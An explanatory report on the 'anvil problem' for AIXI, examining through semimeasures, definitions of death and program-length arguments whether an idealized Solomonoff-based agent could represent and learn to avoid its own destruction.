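# Would a Solomonoff inductor learn to avoid its own death?

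## What are a Solomonoff inductor, AIXI and the anvil argument?

A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal method of prediction. It predicts what comes next in a sequence of data by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the 1960s as a general theory of induction. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions to define AIXI, an agent that no computer can run but that theorists use as a model of what unlimited computing power would make possible. The anvil argument is the objection that AIXI, if it controlled a real robot, might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot understand that the blow would end its observations. Defenders of AIXI reply that such a good learner would learn this the same way it learns everything else.

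### Predicting with programs

Suppose the data are a string of bits, x. A program is also a string of bits. A universal machine U, in effect a programming language with its interpreter, reads the program and writes output one bit at a time, never taking a bit back. The inductor gives x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin ℓ(p) times, so M(x) is the chance that U, fed with coin tosses, writes something that begins with x. (The sum counts each program without any trailing bits that U has not yet read when it finishes writing x. Otherwise every program would come back with endless different tails and the sum would be infinite.) Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,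 give this sum alongside a second construction, a weighted average over a very broad class of probability assignments, which agrees with it up to a constant factor. The second form makes it plain that a hypothesis can be probabilistic: "a fair coin produces these bits" is a hypothesis like any other.

To predict, the inductor compares continuations. The probability that a 0 follows x is M(x0) divided by M(x).

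Take the string 01010101. Suppose that a 10-bit program writes 01 over and over, and that an 11-bit program writes 01 four times and then nothing but 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/2048: one extra bit, half the weight. If no other program fitted the string, M(x) would be 3/2048, and the inductor would expect a 0 next with probability 2/3 and a 1 with probability 1/3. Had the second program needed 20 bits, ten more than its rival, the probability of a 0 would be 1024/1025. (These lengths are invented, and in reality infinitely many programs fit any string, including one that simply contains the string as a list.)

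If a 0 then arrives, the 11-bit program drops out. If both programs had predicted the ninth bit correctly, both would have survived, and the ratio between their weights would still be two to one. In general, data change the relative weight of two programs only when the programs disagree about the data. Two programs that agree on the first million bits and differ afterwards will therefore still have, when they first differ, the exact ratio set by their lengths. Much of the dispute about AIXI and death depends on this fact.

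The complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that expresses it, which depends on the choice of reference machine, U. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this dependence and the uncomputability of the Solomonoff prior as two well-known problems with the framework. One response to the dependence is that inductors with different reference machines converge as they see more data, which helps somewhat if data keep arriving.

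The method is attractive because it comes with a guarantee that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose some program of length ℓ generates the data forever. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ), however long x grows. But M(x) is also no larger than the product of the probabilities that the inductor gave to each bit as it came. Every time the inductor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, that product at least halves, which can happen at most ℓ times. So if a thousand-bit program generates the data, the inductor makes at most a thousand bad predictions, and after the last of them it always favours the correct bit. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not how much harm each one does, which hardly matters for a pure predictor but might matter a lot for an agent that a single mistake could destroy.

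### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. As Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set it out, at each time step the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward (a number). A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, or probabilities of percepts. AIXI mixes all of these hypotheses, written ν, with weights that depend on their complexity K(ν):

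ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions).

Each new percept changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses gain weight if they gave the percept a high probability and lose weight if they gave it a low one. If a hypothesis ruled the percept out, its weight falls to zero.

The choice of action looks ahead to some horizon m. For each action now, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, then the best action after that percept, then every percept that might follow that, and so on. It adds up the rewards along each branch and weights the total by the probability of the branch. In symbols, at time t it picks the action a_t that maximises

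Σ(e_t) max(a_t+1) Σ(e_t+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] · ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m),

where each e is a percept, each r the reward inside it, and each Σ runs over the possible percepts at that step.

Because the sums and maxima alternate, an action that brings little immediate reward can still be the best choice if the next percept may reveal which later actions bring more. AIXI therefore needs no separate curiosity drive, and experiments when it expects the information to increase its later reward by more than the reward it gives up.

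Every "max" in the same formula assumes that AIXI will still be there at a future moment, computing and picking the best action, and critics have focused on this assumption. Joshua Fox points out in a wiki entry that the definition assumes the maximising choice will always follow, even if something has predictably smashed the machine that was supposed to make it (Fox, in *Anvil Problem*). Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is running the player. In this report, a Cartesian agent is one whose design places its own computation outside the world it models, with only percepts and actions passing between them. AIXI's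 hypotheses cannot even include AIXI itself because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes, it is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

### A robot on a cliff

Imagine that AIXI controls a robot on top of a cliff. The robot has a camera and a reward signal. At each step it can stay or jump, and it has never jumped.

Its record so far is a long run of images and rewards in which the action was always "stay". Many hypotheses fit that record equally well but disagree about what follows a jump. By the argument above, if two programs have made the same predictions so far, the ratio of their weights still depends only on their lengths.

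As an invented example, suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step and AIXI plans a thousand steps ahead, so that staying is worth 500. AIXI assigns a 1% probability to finding something at the foot of the cliff that gives a reward of 1 per step. It assigns the other 99% to finding nothing, losing two steps' reward while climbing back up, and carrying on as before. Jumping is then worth about 0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 499, or roughly 504. The robot jumps, even though it expects to find nothing, because on this view of the world a failed experiment loses only 1 of the 500 units of reward it would get by staying.

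If one percentage point of probability moves from "climb back up" to "no reward ever again", jumping is worth 0.01 × 1000 + 0.98 × 499 + 0.01 × 0, or roughly 499, so the robot stays where it is.

So AIXI does not need to be sure that the fall would kill it. With these rewards, its choice depends roughly on whether the fatal hypotheses are together more probable than the ones on which a prize lies at the bottom. Both sets can be very improbable, and the robot has never tried the act that would tell them apart.

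### Where the argument came from

The earliest appearance recorded in Fox's entry is a comment from 15 March 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. He posted it under the blog post "Qualitatively Confused", on a site whose archive later moved to the forum LessWrong. Another reader had said that, with enough processor time, one could build a working AI from AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argued that they would do this to test a hypothesis that the act brings reward, because they cannot represent the possibility of an outside event changing their own computation. He added that the mathematics of AIXI assumes a world in which the agent always has a chance to recover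 what it loses.

AIXI can still operate in a world where mistakes can't be undone. It loses its guarantee of good performance there, but it won't necessarily perform badly.

The name "anvil problem" came from a slightly different problem than Yudkowsky's. Fox's entry quotes a 2012 book chapter that he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, in which AIXI would not care about an anvil that was about to fall on it. Such an agent fails to step out of the way, whereas Yudkowsky's agent fetches the anvil.

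*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue published on LessWrong, gives the fullest statement of the anvil argument. The speakers are "Rob B", who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who wants to keep as much of Solomonoff induction as she can. The cliff example comes from Rob, who says that if the robot's job is to cure cancer, its trainers can punish it for going anywhere near a cliff. If its job is to rescue mountain climbers, he says, they would have to teach it exactly which movements are safe, because one wrong movement could destroy it.

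In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues roughly that AIXI's hypotheses are all about what sort of machinery could be sending it percepts. It can learn that it has a camera, a motor and a set of circuits, and it can predict very well how damage to each of them changes what it perceives. But it will treat these as facts about the machinery, and will not conclude that its own thinking happens in the circuits and stops when they do. And since it has only ever seen percepts followed by more percepts, the simplest programs that fit its history will keep supplying them after the circuits stop. Much of the argument depends on Bensinger's claim that a program needs extra bits to make the percepts end.

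Xia asks what AIXI would expect to perceive after the anvil lands. Rob finds this hard to say. If AIXI has always been in a laboratory, it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on its camera lens spoils the picture, it might expect a smashed camera to give it a clearer view. It might even expect to fly, with no body to weigh it down. Given such expectations, if AIXI suspects that there is a heap of reward at the bottom of a cliff and sees no special danger in jumping, it would be reasonable for it, as a careful Bayesian, to jump and find out.

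### How much the argument claims

People have used the anvil argument to claim that AIXI will destroy itself, and also to make the much weaker claim that nothing guarantees it will protect itself.

Yudkowsky's comment makes the strong claim. Proving it would require showing that the prospect of a prize eventually outweighs the prospect of disaster, whatever reference machine AIXI uses. Neither the comment nor Bensinger's dialogue attempts such a proof. Showing that AIXI doesn't believe in death would not be enough. The robot might be certain that its percepts will continue after the fall but expect them to be dreadful: a black image, a motor that does nothing, a reward stuck at its minimum. It would then stay on the cliff for reasons unrelated to mortality. Similarly, people who expect an afterlife generally avoid deadly risks. One reader who replied to Bensinger said that AIXI need not drop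 the anvil and merely fails to believe that its input can ever stop, which the reader took to be the position of most humans.

The weak claim is much easier to defend. The bound on bad predictions applies only to the percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes. A robot that always stays on the cliff top could correctly predict everything it sees forever and still be completely wrong about jumping.

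An embedded agent's computation is part of the world it models, so the world can change or destroy that computation. As late as 2025, Wyeth and Hutter were still calling AIXI's failures as an embedded agent "commonly asserted", and they set out to prove these assertions. Their theorems concern how well a variant of AIXI predicts when it treats its own actions as part of the data, and do not show that any agent would destroy itself.

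Bensinger's own position is firm about belief and more guarded about behaviour. Rob insists that death is the one thing AIXI will "know" cannot happen, but he also grants that the very best Cartesian agents might avoid destroying themselves. In the comments Bensinger went further and wrote that if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one, then his criticism is "very wrong". That seems the right test, although a conception of death would not be sufficient to save the robot. Four things have to go well, and failure at any of them could send it over the edge:

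- **Representation.** Some hypothesis, or some feature of the mixture, has to stand for the end of the robot's percepts. Martin and colleagues find one in the fact that AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1.
- **Belief.** The hypothesis has to carry enough weight to affect the decision. A possibility that AIXI can represent but to which it gives a probability of 2^(−1000) will not outweigh much.
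- **Evidence.** If the hypothesis starts with too little weight, something in the robot's life has to be able to raise it.
- **Action.** AIXI compares sums of reward, so even a firm belief in death deters it only if being dead scores lower than staying. A robot that receives nothing but punishment on the cliff top may reckon that it does not.

The defenders' reply relies mostly on evidence, since a long education is supposed to provide what the prior did not. But AIXI revises the weights of its hypotheses only when a percept arrives. If the robot jumps and the fall is fatal, no percept arrives, so the correct hypothesis gains no weight. If the robot survives, the percept that arrives counts against every hypothesis on which that jump was certain to be fatal. A living agent therefore never gets direct evidence that a particular fall was fatal.

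Anyone who says that AIXI would learn from experience to fear the cliff must therefore mean experience other than the fatal fall itself. The robot might survive drops from lower ledges, suffer damage that blacks out half the camera image or slows one arm, or see a second robot go over and not get up. Xia is confident that this sort of experience would be plenty. She says that a Solomonoff inductor shown eight deadly things that hurt more as they get closer will do pretty well at predicting the ninth. But the inductor was still receiving percepts after all eight, and it has to predict that it will receive none after the ninth.

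## Can the agent represent the end of its own observations?

In the weeks around *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argued that a standard Solomonoff inductor's hypotheses don't include data sequences that end. This is false for the inductor defined by the sum M(x), but true for a rescaled version that Solomonoff used and defended. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the two predictors share a name.

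### Programs that fall silent

The sum M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, whether or not the program writes anything afterwards. Some programs write x and halt. Others write x and then run forever without writing another bit. All of them add to M(x), but they add to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), because they never produce a next bit. Therefore

M(x) > M(x0) + M(x1).

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) gives this inequality for every string x and describes it as a non-zero probability that the sequence will end. The inequality holds because, for any x, there is a program that outputs the bits of x and then loops forever without outputting anything more.

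In an ordinary probability measure, the probability of a string x equals the probability of x0 plus the probability of x1. A semimeasure M allows M(x0) + M(x1) to be less than M(x). The difference, M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1), is called the semimeasure loss at x. Dividing it by M(x) gives the share of the inductor's confidence, after seeing x, that goes to neither 0 nor 1 as the next bit.

We can extend the example of the string 01010101, which had a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever and an 11-bit program that switches to 1s, by adding a 12-bit program that writes 01 four times and then loops forever without writing anything more. (The lengths are again invented.) The weights are 4/4096, 2/4096 and 1/4096, so M(x) is 7/4096. The inductor now assigns probability 4/7 to the next bit being 0 and 2/7 to it being 1, and the remaining 1/7 is the loss.

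Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with Hutter, made this correction in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI* more than a decade after it appeared. He wrote that standard AIXI does consider histories that terminate, because even if one leaves out the machines that halt, some of the others loop without further output. Bensinger's post had already mentioned these stalled programs in a footnote, as a complication that one could normalise away.

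These programs are in the mixture because no general method can remove them, not because anyone meant them as a model of death. M is uncomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when its output first begins with x. At any moment, some programs have written x and nothing more. The computer cannot always tell which of them are slow and which have stalled, because that would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. AIXI has the same difficulty, and its hypotheses ν are also semimeasures.

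### Normalisation removes the loss

Normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next bit so that they add up to 1. In the formula given by *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the normalised probability of x followed by a bit a is

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the example, 4/7 and 2/7 become 2/3 and 1/3, the same probabilities the inductor gave before the silent program was added to the other two.

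A more drastic remedy is to count only the programs that go on writing forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* calls the result the measure mixture. Its predictions can differ from those of normalisation. Suppose a fourth program, also of 12 bits, writes 01 four times, then a single 1, and then nothing. Normalisation counts this program when predicting the ninth bit and ignores it only afterwards, so the probability of a 1 rises to 3/7. The measure mixture excludes the program from the start because it eventually stops writing, so the probability stays at 1/3.

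Normalising does not make pure prediction worse. M_norm is never smaller than M, so M's guarantee also holds for M_norm, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) concludes that M_norm predicts just as well. A predictor is scored only on the bits that arrive, so this is unsurprising. Researchers have therefore used whichever version is more convenient. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* constructs a proper probability measure before proving its results, while *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) works with semimeasures.

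Whether the mixture is normalised matters more for an agent. If AIXI used a normalised mixture, it would assign probability 1 to receiving another percept whatever it did, even if it jumped off a cliff. Bensinger's claim holds for that agent. Hutter's AIXI uses an unnormalised mixture, so it can assign a probability below 1 to receiving another percept.

### Two definitions of death

Martin and colleagues turned this loss into a definition of death. Given a history and an action a, they define the instantaneous loss of an environment ν as

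L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, a), summed over all possible percepts e.

The agent dies at time t if the environment returns no percept at time t, and the loss is the probability of this. The loss depends on the action, so an environment can have a loss of 0 after "stay" and a loss of 1 after "jump". "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" calls the missing percept death because an agent, in its framework, is only a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. Without a new percept, the rule has no input and the agent takes no further action. For any pattern of death probabilities over time, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

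Under their other definition, the agent still receives percepts after it dies. It enters a death-state if, from then on, it receives one particular percept with probability 1 at every step, whatever it does. The observation in that percept can be anything, such as a black image, because the agent's actions no longer have any effect. The reward in it matters because the agent uses it to judge how good or bad being dead would be.

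The robot might have three kinds of hypothesis about the fall. Under a stopping hypothesis, its percepts end after the jump. Under a blank hypothesis, they become one constant value. Under a continuing hypothesis, they keep changing, perhaps because the robot climbs back up.

An environment could contain both a death-state and some loss, seemingly giving the agent two ways to die. Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues shows that the two are equivalent in practice for an agent that maximises reward, provided that the reward in the death-state is 0.

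For any environment μ, one can construct a partner μ′ that has one extra percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0. Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ. The death percept receives whatever probability μ left unassigned, so the probabilities in μ′ always sum to 1. Once the death percept has appeared, it repeats forever. The theorem states that every policy (rule for choosing actions) has the same value in μ as in μ′.

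The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with the reward at step k multiplied by a discount γ_k. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same for both environments, it is

Σ(k ≥ t) Σ(e_t … e_k) γ_k · r_k · μ(e_t … e_k | history, actions).

The proof sorts the strings of percepts in this sum by whether they contain the death percept. Strings without it have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments, so they contribute equally to both sums. Strings that contain it occur only in μ′. Only another death percept can follow a death percept, so any such string with a non-zero probability ends in one. Its r_k is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. The sums for μ and μ′ are therefore equal.

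For example, suppose the robot plans three steps ahead without discounting. If it jumps, it has an 80% chance of landing safely and collecting a reward of 0.5 at each step. In μ the other 20% is loss, so jumping is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. In μ′ the other 20% leads to three death percepts, each with reward 0, so jumping is worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0, which is also 1.2. If each death percept had a reward of 0.1 instead, jumping would be worth 1.26 in μ′ but still 1.2 in μ.

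So an agent that uses semimeasures behaves as if the reward for being dead were 0, although nothing in its design specifies that reward. It therefore prefers death if every other reward is negative. Martin and colleagues also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly.

The formula given earlier for AIXI's choice of action differs slightly from the value in Theorem 5. It multiplies the whole total r_t + … + r_m by the probability of receiving every percept up to the horizon m, so rewards collected in a branch that ends early don't count. Suppose the robot is certain of two rewards of 0.5 and then has a 20% chance of dying before a third reward of 0.5. The value in Theorem 5 is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, but the earlier formula gives 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Martin and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two ways of writing the value are not equivalent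 for semimeasures. With non-negative rewards, the earlier formula makes early death look at least as bad as the value in Theorem 5 does.

### Does it matter whether the percepts stop or go blank?

Bensinger had asked several AIXI researchers for comments, which he published anonymously. One informally anticipated Theorem 5. This researcher saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black" or "nothing", with a fixed reward, either the worst possible or perhaps a neutral one. AIXI considers every computable possibility of this sort, and the researcher thought it "a bit arbitrary" which of them we call death.

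The theorem confirms this when the fixed reward is 0. It also makes Bensinger's claim less damaging in the one case where it is true. A normalised inductor has no stopping hypotheses, but it has many blank ones, because a program that outputs a black image and a reward of 0 forever after a jump is an ordinary program. When the robot is deciding whether to jump, a blank hypothesis counts against jumping exactly as much as a stopping hypothesis of the same weight.

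Theorem 5 compares a policy's value in one environment with its value in that environment's partner. It does not imply that AIXI considers its observations equally likely to stop or go blank, because those probabilities depend on the lengths of the programs. The two cases also differ in what the robot can infer afterwards. A robot that receives nothing can't suspect anything, but one that receives black images is still receiving evidence, and it may reasonably suspect that it is in an unlit cave and that the picture will return.

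Bensinger also objected, in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, that a halting program is closer to a prediction that everything ends, AIXI included, and does not predict what a world without AIXI would look like. This seems right for a program that halts, but a program can stop producing output without halting. It could go on computing the cliff, the sea and the wrecked robot forever and write nothing more. A commenter called Cyan made the related point that the hypotheses are programs that can model an entire universe, so they can include states of the world in which the agent no longer exists. AIXI's choice would be the same in either case, since it gets no reward from a world that has ended or from one that goes on without it, but the difference would matter to an agent that cared what happened after its death.

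### A symbol for death

In the dialogue, Xia tries several ways of giving AIXI an end to its observations. She first points to its horizon, the time beyond which AIXI ignores all rewards, which she considers equivalent to being dead. Rob answers that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, but an accident can destroy the robot well before then. Xia then suggests deleting every hypothesis that predicts a reward above the minimum after the warning signs of imminent death. Rob doubts that anyone could write this rule down, because it would require listing every pattern of pixels that a webcam might show just before a fatal accident.

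Xia next proposes letting programs write a third symbol, 2, alongside 0 and 1, to mean DEATH. Rob objects that the label alone wouldn't stop AIXI from predicting more 0s and 1s after a 2. So Xia rules out every hypothesis in which anything other than another 2 follows a 2. This rule is easy to define because it refers only to the symbol and requires no list of fatal scenes. If the symbol carries a reward of 0, it is in effect the death-state that Martin and colleagues formalised two years later.

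Xia adds that we might as well allow programs that halt, which she thinks would match the end of a body's computations better than a symbol does. Rob replies that AIXI still wouldn't expect an ending, because encoding one takes extra bits. That may be a good reply, but it is about what AIXI would believe. By this point in the dialogue, Rob is no longer arguing that AIXI couldn't represent death.

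The symbol and the silence are not fully interchangeable. If a program halts, one can replace its halt instruction with a loop that writes 2s. If it runs forever without writing anything more, the loop has to start when the output stops, and no general procedure can detect that moment. So although the partner environment μ′ is always well defined, it might not be among AIXI's hypotheses.

### The loss as ignorance

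So far the missing probability has stood for the chance that the data stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it can just as naturally represent ignorance.

On the death reading, a semimeasure describes a process that may end. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the probability that the sequence ends right after x is the loss at x. One of their examples gives each one-bit string a probability of 1/4, each two-bit string 1/8, and so on, halving with each added bit. This describes a source that has a 1/2 chance of never producing anything and otherwise outputs fair coin flips forever.

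On the ignorance reading, a stalled program has failed to make a prediction, which is different from predicting that observations will end. In the example with the 12-bit silent program, the inductor would assign a probability of at least 4/7 to a 0 and at least 2/7 to a 1, and leave the remaining 1/7 unassigned. The probability of a 0 could then be anything from 4/7 to 5/7. A set of candidate probability distributions like this is called a credal set, and normalisation picks the member in which the probability of a 0 is 2/3.

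An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which in this setting gives the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever its predictors leave unspecified. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which gives the same value as the death reading. An agent that thinks it may die will then make the same choices as a pessimistic agent that thinks its predictors have a gap.

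They can disagree if the reward never falls as low as 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. On the death reading, the chance of still receiving percepts at step t is also 2^(−t), so always choosing action 2 is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, and the agent should choose action 1.

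On the ignorance reading, the worst that can fill the gap is a reward of 1 per step, the lowest in this environment. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the value of always choosing action 2 is then higher than 2/3. Counting each missing step at a reward of 1 adds 2/3 and brings the value to 4/3, so the agent now prefers the dangerous action to the safe one. Normalisation ignores the gap and would raise the value to 2.

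Neither reading is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and an agent that filled the gap with the best possible rewards would jump off the cliff eagerly. The death reading raises another problem if the agent pursues something other than a sum of rewards. Someone must then decide how good each possible history is if it stops at that point, because 0 is no longer the default value.

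Programs can stop producing output for different reasons. One program might model the robot, its camera and the rocks below, and stop because the fall wrecks the modelled camera. Another might have a fault that makes it hang whenever the action "jump" appears in its input. Both add to the loss after a jump, and AIXI's formula treats them alike. But the faulty program would add just as much if "jump" meant a small hop on level ground. How well the loss reflects real danger depends on how much of it comes from programs like the one that models the rocks, and therefore on how long those programs are.

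## Is death a more complex hypothesis than survival?

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger granted that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that could lead it to good decisions about its own hardware. He worried about how little prior probability those programs would get. He still thought that making the percepts end takes extra bits.

If he is right, a long education may not help much, because experience can't change the relative weight of hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. So we need to know whether the stopping hypotheses or the continuing ones are longer, and by how much.

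### The argument from HALT

Rob's argument in the dialogue is about Turing machines, simple abstract computers defined by a table of states and transitions. He says a machine that can write 0, write 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only write 0 or 1. The robot's record contains no halts, so a HALT instruction would make a program longer without improving its fit. The shortest program that fits the record will therefore have no HALT instruction, and it will keep producing percepts after the robot has jumped.

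Rob also claims that for any program that writes the record so far and then a special DEATH symbol forever, there is a shorter program that writes the same record and then more of the same. Bensinger has made a similar claim about blank hypotheses, that a program that switches to a null value at some point is always longer than some other program that writes the same output up to that point and then writes garbage.

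Rob concludes that a Solomonoff inductor that has seen only 0s and 1s will never strongly expect anything else. Xia questions the word "never", arguing that an inductor shown the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should rank highly a program that continues with 2 and then 0 forever. Rob thinks this change is too mild to be a fair comparison. He thinks predicting the end of all percepts is more like predicting that PINEAPPLE will come after 6, 4, 2 in a sequence that has so far contained only numbers.

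Xia answers that she only needs an endless run of 0s, since it can represent death. Rob replies that the robot's record will be messy. In the robot's past, every run of 0s was eventually followed by a 1, and every punishment eventually stopped. He thinks the simplest program that explains this record is very unlikely to predict a permanent 0 after the jump.

Suppose your toaster kept burning and cutting you in implausible ways this morning, and you now have to judge how likely the universe is to cease to exist if you try to make toast again. Rob also suggests that death would look something like this to a Solomonoff inductor. Death seems simple to us, he says, only because we already know that we are part of the world and expect something unusual to happen when an anvil hits the brain we think with.

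### Deleting the HALT

At least one reader asked why the claim about HALT was true, and another sketched a proof. If a Turing machine fits the record so far and has a HALT state, we can delete that state and redirect every transition that led to it to any other state. The machine has not halted yet, so it has never used those transitions. The altered machine therefore produces the same record with one state fewer.

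The construction works, but it proves less than Bensinger needs, because the altered machine may never write another bit even though it no longer halts. If the redirected transition leads into a loop that writes nothing, deleting the HALT only produces a shorter hypothesis in which the output stops.

Deleting the HALT state from several different halting machines can also produce the same smaller machine. Suppose a machine with no HALT state has sixteen transitions it has not yet used. Redirecting any one of them to a new HALT state gives a halting machine that still fits the record, and deleting that state can give back the original machine. So at least sixteen halting machines correspond to the original. If each takes three more bits to describe than the original, each has an eighth of the original's weight, and the sixteen together have twice its weight.

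Suppose that Bensinger could repair both faults, so that every stopping program had a continuing partner of its own that was k bits shorter. The continuing programs would then have at least 2^k times the total weight of the stopping programs, and the probability of stopping would be at most

1 / (2^k + 1).

For k = 1 this is 1/3, for k = 6 it is about 1.5%, and for k = 20 it is about one in a million. Only the last is close to "never". In the invented example of the robot on the cliff, one percentage point of probability was enough to change the robot's choice. An argument that death takes more bits therefore doesn't establish much until someone says how many more.

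Another problem with Rob's comparison between machines that can halt and machines that can't is that the inductor measures every program's complexity on the same reference machine. If that machine has a HALT instruction, every program can use it, and a program doesn't become simpler by never using it.

### Adding up the garbage

Bensinger's claim about null values and garbage is harder to assess. Any particular stream of garbage needs a long program, which has to contain either the stream or a recipe for it, whereas "write 0 from now on" is about as short as an instruction can be. This suggests that he has the comparison backwards. But the universal distribution, as Wyeth and Hutter give it, sums over all the programs that fit the data, and there are a great many ways to write garbage.

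Suppose that the instruction "from here on, copy the rest of this program to the output" takes 5 bits, and that 20 arbitrary bits follow it. Each such program has 25 extra bits, but there are 2^20 of them. Since 2^20 × 2^(−25) = 2^(−5), together they have the same total weight as one program with 5 extra bits. The complexity penalty for garbage as a class is therefore only the length of the instruction that begins it. The penalty for a null stream is likewise roughly the length of the instruction that begins it, and neither instruction has to be longer than the other.

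This kind of sum can support Bensinger's argument elsewhere. The percepts can stop at a given point in only one way but continue in any number of ways, so comparing the shortest stopping program with the shortest continuing one may underestimate the probability of continuing.

Bensinger also has a good point that specifying when the percepts end takes extra bits. The 12-bit program that wrote 01 four times and then stopped had to contain the number four, or something equivalent, while the 10-bit program that wrote 01 forever did not. A program that produces the robot's record by some simple rule and then stops producing output at the first jump needs an extra line about jumping. If every hypothesis about death added the ending as a separate instruction, Bensinger would be largely right.

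### Falling silent without a HALT

But the ending might follow from something the program computes anyway. Consider a program that models the cliff, the sea and the robot, and repeats three steps:

1. Move the modelled world forward by one tick, using the robot's latest action.
2. Find the robot's working camera and reward sensor.
3. Write out what they register.

While the robot stays on the cliff, the program writes a percept on each loop. If the robot jumps, the modelled camera breaks on the modelled rocks and step 2 finds nothing. The program might then search the same instant forever, or return to step 1 and try again at the next tick, but it writes nothing as long as the search fails.

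In this program, the camera breaks because of the same physics that the program uses to predict waves, shadows and falling stones. The program has no separate HALT instruction that could be deleted, and no line about jumping. To keep the percepts coming after the crash, a programmer would have to use extra bits to specify what to write when there is no working camera.

Xia's countdown illustrates the same thing. A program that repeatedly subtracts 2 from a quantity that can't go below zero will predict an endless run of zeros without any instruction to stop. Rob is surely right that the robot's record of pixels won't look like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, but the charge in a battery or the height of a falling robot can run down to zero inside the modelled world. A program that models the world can also explain why earlier black images ended. Perhaps someone took off the lens cap, which wouldn't bring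 back the images once the camera is destroyed.

The toaster comparison now looks less apt. We know of no way that making toast could end the universe, so that hypothesis needs a large and arbitrary addition. In the program above, the universe carries on after the fall, and only the data from one broken machine stops.

Step 2 hides two complications. The first is that the silence may not be permanent. If the program tries again at every tick, and an engineer in the model repairs the camera a week later, the program will write its next percept then. AIXI would receive this percept straight after the last one before the crash, as if the week had been skipped. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Armok_GoB proposed teaching AIXI that whenever its connection to the world is broken, time skips forward to when someone restores it. AIXI should then predict that nobody will ever reconnect it if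 it is destroyed.

The other complication is how the program locates a camera. A program that locks on to one particular camera stops outputting percepts when that camera breaks. A program that searches for the nearest working camera at every tick might switch to one on another robot and continue with percepts from that robot's point of view. This hypothesis is strange, but the program might still be short.

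### Who needs the exception?

Cyan argued in the comments that survival is the hypothesis that needs special treatment. As AIXI learns how the world works, it rules out the programs that get the world wrong in general. In Cyan's view, a remaining program that still predicts ordinary percepts after AIXI's hardware has been smashed needs a special rule for that piece of the universe, which makes it longer than a program that applies the same rules to all matter. Cyan acknowledged that this intuition is "quite at odds" with the one about chopping off a HALT. Cyan also asked Bensinger what had caused him to know that he is embodied, presumably because AIXI might have access to the same sort of evidence.

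Rob makes the opposite claim in the dialogue. He says that for every program that treats minds as physical, there are simpler ones that copy its account of the past and then predict something non-physical. He doesn't show why they would be simpler. The obvious way to write such a program is to include the whole of the original and add the departure, which takes more bits. A shorter program would have to produce the same record of the past in some other way.

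A commenter called itaibn0 made a better objection, pointing out that any program to which AIXI gives weight must already give the agent's hardware a special role. That hardware is the part of the modelled universe that correlates with AIXI's inputs and actions, and without those correlations AIXI would have no reason to consider the modelled universe at all. Cyan replied that AIXI can learn which hardware supplies its percepts, which is consistent with ordinary physics, but that the hardware is not special in the different sense that would let the percepts outlast it.

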